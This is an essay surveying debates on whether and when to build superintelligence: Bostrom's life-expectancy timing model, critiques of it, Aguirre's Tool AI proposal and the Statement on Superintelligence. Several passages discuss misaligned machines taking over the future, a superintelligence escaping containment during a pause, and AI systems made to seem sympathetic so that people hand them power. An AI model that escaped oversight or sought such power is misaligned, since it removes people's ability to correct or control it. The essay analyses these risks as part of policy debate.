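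If humans somehow never built superintelligence, he put the odds at four to one that aliens, or an AI built by aliens, would eventually overpower them. He warned that these numbers were off the cuff. He expected aliens to exist because intelligent life seems to have appeared on Earth fairly early in the universe's history. This is what we would expect if intelligent life arises easily, since expanding civilisations would eventually claim everything and only species that evolved early would get a chance to exist. If it arises rarely, there is no particular reason for humans to be early. He considered this weak-to-moderate evidence for aliens and guessed that the nearest are more than 100 million light years away.

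He then considered the case where no aliens come. Converted into probabilities, his odds give humans about a 14% chance of achieving at least 95% of the future's potential value. They give a further 68% chance of what he calls a "weak utopia", which falls short of that but is at least as good as a universe full of flourishing human civilisations. So one of the best-known pessimists about AI guesses that an undisturbed humanity would have about a four in five chance of a splendid future without superintelligence. He still calls that outcome a huge tragedy compared with what was possible, since a weak utopia might be worth only a small part of the maximum. His case that never building superintelligence would be disastrous therefore depends heavily on aliens coming and on how high he sets the maximum.

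The essay supports Bostrom's reading that Soares objects mainly to the timing of superintelligence. In 2022 Soares saw no plausible way for humanity to avoid building it forever, and he noted that few people were asking for a permanent halt.

### Whether machines could inherit the future

All of this assumes that a universe run by misaligned machines is lost, which some people deny. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines. His "Cosmists" want to build them even if that puts the human species at risk, and his "Terrans" want to stop them. A Cosmist would not consider the stars wasted if people died out, as long as something greater than people used them.

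Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines through rewards, is calmer about a similar prospect. He argues that AI will inevitably succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, because nobody can coordinate the whole world to prevent it and the most intelligent beings tend to gain power. He thinks people should plan for this succession and could welcome the machines as a kind of offspring. But an inevitable succession could still be bad. Parents have some reason to expect that their children will love and enjoy things the parents recognise. People disagree about whether we can expect the same of machines.

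In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano thought that comparing AI to our children was no more likely to be accurate than comparing it to companies. We can imagine our mechanical descendants spreading through the galaxy and making their own odd sort of art, but we can also imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and maximising something like profit. He saw nothing in how people develop AI that rules out the PepsiCo version.

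Christiano also distinguished between whether a machine can suffer and whether it would be good for its aims to be fulfilled. People should not mistreat a machine that can suffer, but it could still make terrible use of the universe, and its aims matter much more for the long future than its feelings. He worried that developers would soon be able to make systems seem sympathetic whatever the systems' aims, so that anyone who refused to hand over power to them would look like a monster.

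He did think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning that handing them the world would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. His best candidate was a civilisation that had evolved inside a simulation of Earth, since it would have come about much as humanity did, though he thought this way of making an AI was implausible. If he had to guess, he said, successors of this kind might recover a quarter of the value that humanity loses by failing at alignment, but further thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. Because he was so uncertain, he preferred an aligned AI, which would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

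*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more hopeful about a future run by unaligned AI. It argues, based partly on a Twitter poll by its author, that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, dismiss such a future because they picture an AI that only wants to make paperclips. Real AIs might have far richer aims and might even be more conscious than people are. Few humans devote themselves to maximising total wellbeing, so a future run by humans may also be less valuable than its defenders suppose.

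Soares is happy for the right machines to inherit the stars. He would count it as a win if the future were full of artificial minds having fun in ways he could not understand. But in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argues that a broad concern for all kinds of minds is itself a particular value, and that an AI will not acquire it automatically any more than it will come to like vanilla ice cream. If people want a machine to care about such things, they have to find out how to make it do so.

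Soares also doubts that most such machines would experience anything. He guessed there was a 90% chance that fewer than one in a hundred randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. As an illustration, he imagined a time machine that performs a random sequence of actions and, unless the universe ends up full of paperclips, resets time and tries another. To anyone inside that universe, the device would look like an unstoppable planner, yet it never thinks or feels. The example shows that a machine could in principle be powerful without experiencing anything. It is little evidence about the systems that companies will actually build, and nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to settle whether those would be conscious.

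Whether a universe controlled by a machine would be a loss thus depends on the machine's goals and on whether anyone is there to experience the result. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that a fully indifferent, unconscious machine might even be worse than human extinction by other means, because it would take stars that some other living species might have reached.

### Whether unborn people can lose anything

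The most basic objection to the impersonal argument is that the 10²⁹ people in Bostrom's estimate do not exist. If humanity never settles the supercluster, they never will, so they cannot be disappointed or lose anything the way a man who dies of cancer at fifty loses decades of life he wanted.

In a footnote to his 2003 paper, Bostrom observed that nearly any action that changes the future much also changes who is born, because different sperm fertilise different eggs. A policy that speeds up space settlement would therefore rarely make life better for a particular future person, but would replace one set of possible people with another. On the person-affecting view, this gives no general reason to act, however many possible people there are. The case for superintelligence then rests on what it could do for people already alive. Bostrom saw in 2003 that this would make speed much more important,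 and his 2026 paper works out the argument in detail.

Defenders of the impersonal view reply with the case of a child whose whole life would be agony. Almost everybody agrees that it would be wrong to create that child, even though the child would otherwise never have existed. If possible misery counts against creating someone, it is hard to explain why possible happiness should not count in favour. Many people accept this difference because a duty to prevent suffering feels very different from a duty to produce more happy people, but philosophers have not agreed on a principle that justifies it.

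One intermediate view is that additional happy lives are good but each adds less than the one before, so the total value of human history approaches a ceiling. A hundred billion good lives might bring the total most of the way to that ceiling, and 10³⁸ more would then add little. Ord acknowledges that his framework does not cover this view, because the view makes the value of a life depend on how many other people ever live. He also notes that the framework leaves out parts of morality that don't involve adding up value, such as personal freedom or rules that nobody may break.

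### Whether a great future needs superintelligence

Even if every number in the impersonal argument is right, it is unclear why the argument requires AI. Bostrom's smaller estimate depends on spacecraft and places to live near other stars, but not on a mind smarter than a human one. If people could develop these things on their own but took a million years longer, at Ord's rate they would lose one five-thousandth of the reachable galaxies. Those who hold the impersonal view consider that loss trivial.

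Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that people can do without superintelligence, "at least for a while", and still get much of what AI promises from other systems that remain tools. This leaves open whether to build superintelligence eventually, so it doesn't contradict Bostrom or Soares on never building it. The chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) questions whether superintelligence could deliver the benefits people expect. It particularly criticises the proposal to let known problems such as climate change get worse for now in the hope that a superintelligence will later solve them.

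Soares answered that without superintelligence, people would have to do the same work "the long way". He thought that enormous numbers of people could get a good part of it done if they cooperated well, went slowly and avoided locking themselves into a bad state. But unless groups that disliked the existing order could always leave and start again elsewhere, he saw a large risk that humanity would settle into a dark state and never make much use of the stars.

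Soares's scenario also rules out any radical increase in human intelligence, so it is stricter than a ban on superintelligence alone. He said the result would depend a lot on how much enhancement or help from AI people allowed themselves. A civilisation that refused to build superintelligence but made its own members much cleverer might lose far less than his scenario suggests. But whoever enforced the refusal would need the power to stop everybody, everywhere, for as long as the technology remained possible. Soares thought that a world which never built superintelligence would in practice have fallen under a permanent dictatorship hostile to changing human nature, and such a government might also forbid enhancement and starships.

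## The case that people alive today lose more by not building

Almost everybody alive now will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence could bring that improvement, so people alive today have a reason to want it for their own sake. In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom asked how large a risk of extinction they should accept for the sake of their own health and survival, and how long they should wait for the risk to fall. Under many of the assumptions he tried, they should accept a large risk and wait a few years at most.

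His argument about the stars favored delay, since it implied that one more percentage point of safety would justify waiting 10 million years. On the person-affecting view, though, even a 50-year delay would deprive most people alive today of everything superintelligence could have done for them.

Bostrom kept to that view throughout the paper and considered only what he calls "mundane" matters, such as illness, ageing and accidents. He left out aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation, which he thinks are relevant but harder to handle. When he posted the paper on the LessWrong forum, he said he had planned to cover the impersonal view too but had left it for future work "which might never get done". He also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

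### The surgery analogy

Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong, because somebody who declines to play Russian roulette is no worse off, while people who decline to build superintelligence go on dying. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

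His own comparison is with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. Whether and when to have it depends on how much the patient minds risk, how much better life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. In the comparison, safety research makes the surgeon more skilful.

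### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the argument, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that a successful launch would permanently give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, about 0.07% a year, people would live for about 1,400 years on average.

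If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. In other words, a 35-fold gain in lifespan is worth taking at odds of up to 34 to 1 against.

The general formula also allows for a change in how good life is. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after it. A launch is then worthwhile if:

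*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Bostrom also worked out the limit for a much more modest medical advance that adds only 20 years:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The 97% limit comes mostly from the 1,400-year figure and depends little on everybody getting the treatment. If only half of the survivors got it and the rest lived the usual 40 more years, the limit would still be about 94%.

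Bostrom says in a footnote that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. One reader objected that the model would then justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Someone could accept a 97% risk of death for themselves and still reject that exchange as a policy, but the model treats the two as equivalent because it only adds up years.

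### Choosing a date

People could build superintelligence later, instead of now or never. If safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, waiting reduces the risk, but some people will die in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model calculates the date at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

He takes *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, which correspond to the two life expectancies. The catastrophe probability starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year. It is easier to do the calculation with a continuous rate of decline, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so that the risk of a launch at time *t* is:

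*P*(*t*) = *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)

The number of years a person can expect to live is then:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))/*m*₁

The part before the plus sign is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The part after it is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. At the best date, a slightly longer wait neither raises nor lowers *E*. Differentiating, setting the result to zero and cancelling the common factor gives:

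*m*₁ + *rP* = *m*₀(1 − *P*)

The left side is what a little more waiting gains, namely some extra ordinary life and a lower risk. The right side is what it costs, the chance of dying just before a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for *P* gives the risk at the best launch date:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Since *P* also equals *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*), the best date *T* is:

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

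If this is negative, people should launch at once. Otherwise, a higher starting risk *p*₀ makes people wait longer but, for a given rate of progress, does not change the risk at the best launch date.

Suppose that a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone:

| Yearly fall in risk (*g*) | *r* | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 69% | None | 50% |
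| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 2.303 | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waits are short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are long only if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. With an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, which is the correct figure for the neighbouring entry, an initial risk of 80%, and looks like a copying error.) If safety never improves, *r* is zero and the limit is 97% again, so at an initial risk of 99% nobody should ever launch.

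The model makes the simplifying assumption that people are as likely to die at 20 as at 80, which shortens the waits considerably. Under this assumption, 2.5% of people die every year from the start. In reality, about 0.75% of people die each year (62 million out of just over eight billion), because most people die old and the world's population is fairly young. Using 0.75% for *m*₀ in the example with 10% yearly progress would lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to about 20 and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. This overcorrects, because people alive today would die at a faster rate as they aged. The best wait for a realistic population would fall between the two.

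### Impatience, quality of life and fear of loss

Bostrom then added three complications, one on top of another. The waits below are again for an initial risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | Adding a 3% discount rate | Adding life twice as good | Adding risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
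| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

A discount rate of 3% means that people care 3% less about a year of life for each year they have to wait for it, quite apart from the chance that they won't live to see it. This weakens the case for a gamble more than the table suggests. Discounted at 3%, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33. The highest risk that people should accept when choosing between now and never therefore drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom concludes that such adjustments do not overturn his basic result, and he is mostly right about the length of a pause. But someone who discounts at this rate and faces a 50% risk that will never fall should refuse a launch that would be worthwhile in the model without discounting.

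If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the same limit rises back to 72%. Further improvements in quality have less and less effect, because people who badly want that better life also want to be sure of getting it. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress in safety, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at once at a risk above 34%. Greater impatience can also shorten the wait instead of lengthening it if life after the launch is better. With 10% yearly progress and an initial risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality doubles.

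Bostrom accounts for risk aversion because an extra decade means more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. He observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot. He therefore lets the value of *x* years grow as *x* to the power 0.74, an exponent he took from research in health economics. A person with that attitude would turn down the coin toss, but with 40 years left would accept it if winning left them more than about 102 years to live. Many people would presumably still refuse. Researchers estimated the exponent from choices about ordinary lifespans, and it is unclear whether people would feel the same about a gamble involving centuries.

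### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the model has treated superintelligence as something people could launch today. Bostrom's more realistic version divides the time before launch into the years until AGI exists and any pause between then and large-scale deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, because researchers could at last examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. The easiest problems would then run out. His illustrative schedule has the risk falling like this:

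| Time since AGI became available | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | 2% |

In Bostrom's schedule, the first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk by about 48%. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years and the risk at launch is about 20%. This calculation includes the discount rate, better quality of life and risk aversion. Across his scenarios, the best pause is very often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where progress slows in his schedule. The recommended pause is therefore short largely because of the schedule, for which he gives reasons but no measurements.

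The windfall also makes it attractive to reach AGI sooner. If the people in this example could skip the five years, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%, accepting six extra percentage points of risk to save five years. When the initial risk is 80%, they should not launch any earlier than they would have anyway.

Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move quickly towards AGI but be ready to slow down when they scale it up and deploy it, as a ship crosses open water quickly but docks carefully, because a month of caution adds the most safety at that stage. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly executed pause could backfire.

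The advice depends on being able to contain a superintelligence during the pause before launch. In the model, all the danger arrives at launch, and a system that researchers are still studying cannot hurt anyone. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, only a gradual spread of increasingly capable systems, but he expects the same trade-offs to apply. They would apply much less well if a superintelligence could escape from the laboratory during the pause, because hurrying to build it would then bring forward the danger as well as the benefits.

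He also considered a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails the test equals its risk at that moment. These tests can expose a very dangerous system, because it will fail repeatedly, but they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

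Tests remove the need to fix a launch date in advance. People can launch early after a series of passes and hold back after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Tests help in both cases, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

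### Who would want to hurry

The best launch date for superintelligence differs from person to person. An eighty-year-old with heart failure may not survive a five-year pause, whereas a healthy twenty-year-old very probably will. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore thinks, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people should.

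Many ethicists hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. This view usually favours building superintelligence even earlier. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait on average, because their lower life expectancy outweighs their younger age.

The conclusion depends on whether the old count as badly off or as fortunate because they have already had long lives. Bostrom argues against the second view by imagining a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty unless they get a treatment that would let them live to fifty. There is only one dose, and he finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far.

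Bostrom gives more attention to the "full cup" view, which holds that a life of about seventy years is complete and further years add little. If that were true, the best date for building superintelligence would be significantly later, because the young would risk losing their seventy years and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over by Tsevat and colleagues (1998), in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. That is decent evidence that very old people want to go on living, though it is little help in judging whether anyone would want a thousand more years.

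### What people would actually accept

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström names Bostrom as one of the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, but says that Bostrom's paper dismayed him. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom himself did so much to establish. Bostrom can reply that he was only exploring one moral view, but Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the other half is published.

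Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He imagines asking an average person how likely an AI apocalypse in 2030 would have to be before they turned down the chance to live to 1,000. He expects the person to find the question absurd rather than name a figure, even one as low as 1%. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to gamble with people's lives on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests, and he complains that the paper never mentions their consent.

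The 95% figure that Häggström attacks applies only if safety research makes no progress and people do not discount the future. But his point about preferences does not depend on that figure. In the example with a 1.3-year pause, which includes discounting and risk aversion, people still launch at a 20% risk of killing everyone.

On LessWrong, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar criticism. He argued that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis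 he had put off.

That last reply is the weakest, because a view that counts only existing people can still count a living grandmother's wish that humanity survive her. Counting such wishes can also make a large difference. One reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the basic model, with a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, they could then wait about 19.6 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

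People disagree about how much the public cares about the distant future. One participant in the thread noted that birth rates are falling worldwide and that political debate is nearly always about people who are alive now. He cited a survey in which Schubert and colleagues found that people do not judge extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He was confident that practically any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. The two views are partly compatible, since people can care much less about their descendants than about themselves and still care enough to wait another ten years.

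### Whether the paper hides its main assumption

Habryka's larger complaint was that the choice of moral view determines the answer before any modelling begins. If only existing people matter and only AI can save them, they should gamble on AI. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. He thought a paper that rests on such an assumption should examine it, and should not state without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

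Bostrom pointed out that the assumption is in the paper's title, which ends with the words "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka objected that existing people also care about what comes after them. Bostrom said that, all things considered, he does not endorse the person-affecting view. He regards it as one component of a more plausible view, like one party in a parliament, and wanted to find out what that party would vote for. He added that his earlier papers had explored the impersonal view in the same one-sided way, and that the impersonal view is even further from how governments behave. He conceded that people might well quote the paper out of context, as Kulveit feared.

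The paper says in its opening pages that it will follow one moral view to its conclusions, which is a reasonable thing to do, but its wording is sometimes stronger than that. The version on Bostrom's website says it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the forum version says this "becomes plausible". Either way, the claim is about life expectancy, so it gives advice only to someone who wants to maximise it.

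### Outcomes worse than death

In the model, a launch leads either to long, healthy lives or to a quick death for everyone. A commenter called cousin_it raised a third possibility, in which the powerful align a superintelligence with themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to do this once machines did all the work better. He answered that some people enjoy dominating others.

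It is easy to see what this would do to the simplest model. Let *y* be the probability that people live for 1,400 years in conditions so bad that each year is as bad as an ordinary year is good. A launch is then worthwhile only if:

(1 − *x* − *y*) × 1,400 − *y* × 1,400 > 40

which simplifies to *x* + 2*y* < 97%. Each percentage point of this outcome counts as much as two percentage points of extinction, and more than two if the conditions are worse. A small chance of it would not change the result, but a large one would, and the surgery analogy makes it easy to overlook because a botched operation does not usually last for a thousand years.

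### Longer lives without superintelligence

The argument's urgency comes from assuming that people will otherwise die at the usual age. Several readers objected that Bostrom modelled safety progress in detail but never estimated how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. If medicine alone gave people alive today even a one in five chance of the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 312 years instead of 40, and the highest acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 78%.

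Bostrom examined what would happen if such a breakthrough came. If people became confident that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would be about as bad for them as a 9.5-year wait is now (five years at the present rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it). In the scenario with AGI five years away, Bostrom found that if the overall death rate dropped to 1 in 1,400 when AGI became available, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years at an initial risk of 50%. At an initial risk of 95%, it would grow from 5 to 13.6 years, or to 29.4 years if people also discounted the future at 1.5% rather than 3%. If the death rate instead doubled at about that time, for example because of war or AI-designed diseases, the best pause at 95% risk would shrink to 1.3 years.

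Another reader proposed cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, people who die during a long pause could still live longer lives. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing preservation methods are good enough, but noted that hardly anybody signs up. He expected longevity medicine to spread more easily. Progress on it has been slow so far, but he hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He said that if people could somehow become safe from both their own deaths and the collapse of civilisation, the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly and with much less risk.

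## The case for waiting, or for building narrower AI

People would have much less reason to hurry towards superintelligence if a less dangerous kind of AI could keep them alive. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on large-scale risks from technology, thinks it largely could. He accepts that advanced AI could do enormous good, but in *Keep The Future Human* he proposes that developers stop short of AGI and superintelligence for now and build AI tools instead.

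### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre would forbid AI systems that are autonomous, general and intelligent, all to a high degree, including AGI and superintelligence. A system is autonomous if it acts without a person directing each step, general if it can handle many kinds of task, and intelligent if it does its tasks well. He considers each property fairly harmless on its own. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is intelligent. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he would let companies build them under careful management.

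He calls what remains "Tool AI" and doesn't claim that it is safe. A chainsaw can cut off a leg, but it has no aims of its own for its owner to worry about, as a pet tiger does. The category is broad and includes a knowledgeable "oracle" that answers questions but takes no action, as well as composite systems in which several AI models and ordinary programs share a job while people monitor each step.

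Aguirre wants every tool to be under "meaningful human control", with people making the important decisions themselves. Where a system does act alone, its makers would have to state how likely it is to fail and justify that estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model.

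The practical weakness of Aguirre's boundary is that companies earn money by moving towards it. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Longer tasks mean more autonomy, in systems that are already general and increasingly capable. Aguirre thought people could probably manage tools that stayed about as powerful as the best systems when he was writing, but developers have since gone well beyond those. So a government would have to enforce the boundary, and he suggests limits on computing power as one way to do it.

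### How much medicine tools could deliver

Aguirre argues that we "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at tools. He says the world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, and they need powerful instruments more than they need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks medical advances would be little use if AI caused a global war or the collapse of society first.

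The size of that loss depends partly on which stage of medical research is slowest. AI can speed up the search for a drug, but somebody still has to test the drug on people. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that targets it. *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial with 71 patients in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial is good evidence that narrow AI can help find a promising drug, but weak evidence that the drug works, because each group had fewer than 20 patients and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

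Ageing is harder to study. To test whether a treatment makes people live longer, researchers have to follow them for decades or find a measurement that reliably predicts lifespan, and they have not agreed on one.

Bostrom also doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments must pass through long trials and then reach patients around the world. The same obstacles would slow a superintelligence's treatments, unless it could predict their effects so well that trials became unnecessary. In his basic model, there is no such delay, and death rates fall on the day of the launch. Adding a ten-year lag lowers life expectancy after a successful launch from 1,400 years to about 1,100, which hardly changes his result. Slow trials therefore add little to the case for tools. It matters more whether people using tools could find the same treatments at all, and how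 many years later, but there is little evidence on either point.

Aguirre's second argument is that even if some great benefit does require AGI, people can wait until they know how to build it safely. "Almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards, he says, whereas rushing could kill everybody. On the impersonal view this is nearly right, but for people alive today it holds only if the wait is short. At the present rate of 62 million deaths a year, a twenty-year wait would see about 1.2 billion people die, about a seventh of the world's population.

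### Who has to agree

Häggström thinks the prospects for radical life extension under an aligned superintelligence "look excellent", but he still opposes the race to build one. He gave his reasons before Bostrom's paper appeared, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), where he imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, but the passengers would refuse because the jump has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

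Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which was about to release its AI model GPT-5. He concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back, because nobody knew the probability of disaster and eight billion lives were at stake instead of four. The driver had also at least asked his passengers. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the paper's date, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't refute Häggström's argument, because a driver has no right to attempt the jump without asking his passengers, even if he lands it.

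The taxi analogy fits Bostrom's argument poorly in one respect, because five minutes is trivial compared with a thousand years of life. A better objection is about consent. Bostrom compares superintelligence to heart surgery, but a surgeon must get the patient's permission even after calculating that the operation would lengthen the patient's life.

Häggström does not think medical consent can simply be extended to the whole world, though. Drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, he points out that if every affected person had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project, including those that have made people richer. Without a veto, some people will bear a risk they haven't agreed to, which Hansson would not call informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom,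 he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Häggström would require the world's permission to build superintelligence, but none to refrain. Even if most people gave permission, they could be gambling with the lives of a minority who refused. A ban also binds people who never agreed to it, such as a cancer patient who would gladly take the risk. Häggström's condition treats the present situation as the default, although Bostrom's main complaint is that the present situation kills people. Häggström could answer that a company that launches a deadly machine kills people, while a government that delays a life-saving one only fails to save them. Many people accept that distinction, but it needs its own defence when so many lives are at stake. No institution exists that could ask the whole world, so in practice his condition would work as a long ban.

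### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. These conditions are like the ones Aguirre and Häggström want. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition with the same text by the campaign group Ekō.

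According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no other open letter about AI safety has had such a broad group of signatories. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and three of the most prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

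These people agree more about the next few years than about the long run. Someone who wants superintelligence in 2050 can sign the proposal alongside someone who never wants it. The actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" to reach for superintelligence, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it "completely unnecessary", but Bengio described what scientists would have to work out to "safely advance" towards it. Russell said the proposal was not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense, and merely required adequate safety measures.

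The signatories do not say how many scientists make a consensus, how much of the public must agree and in which country, or who decides that the two conditions have been met. Bostrom thinks a rule permitting AGI once it meets a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration that covers advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Yet on Bostrom's reading they would still build superintelligence eventually, and they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to guide humanity through the transition. Those people would first have to be born and grow up, so the wait would last decades at least. Because the treaty would have no end date, some future government would have to decide when to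 build superintelligence.

### What the public has said

If public agreement is a condition, opinion polls give some idea of how far away it is. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, and told respondents that supporters promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026.

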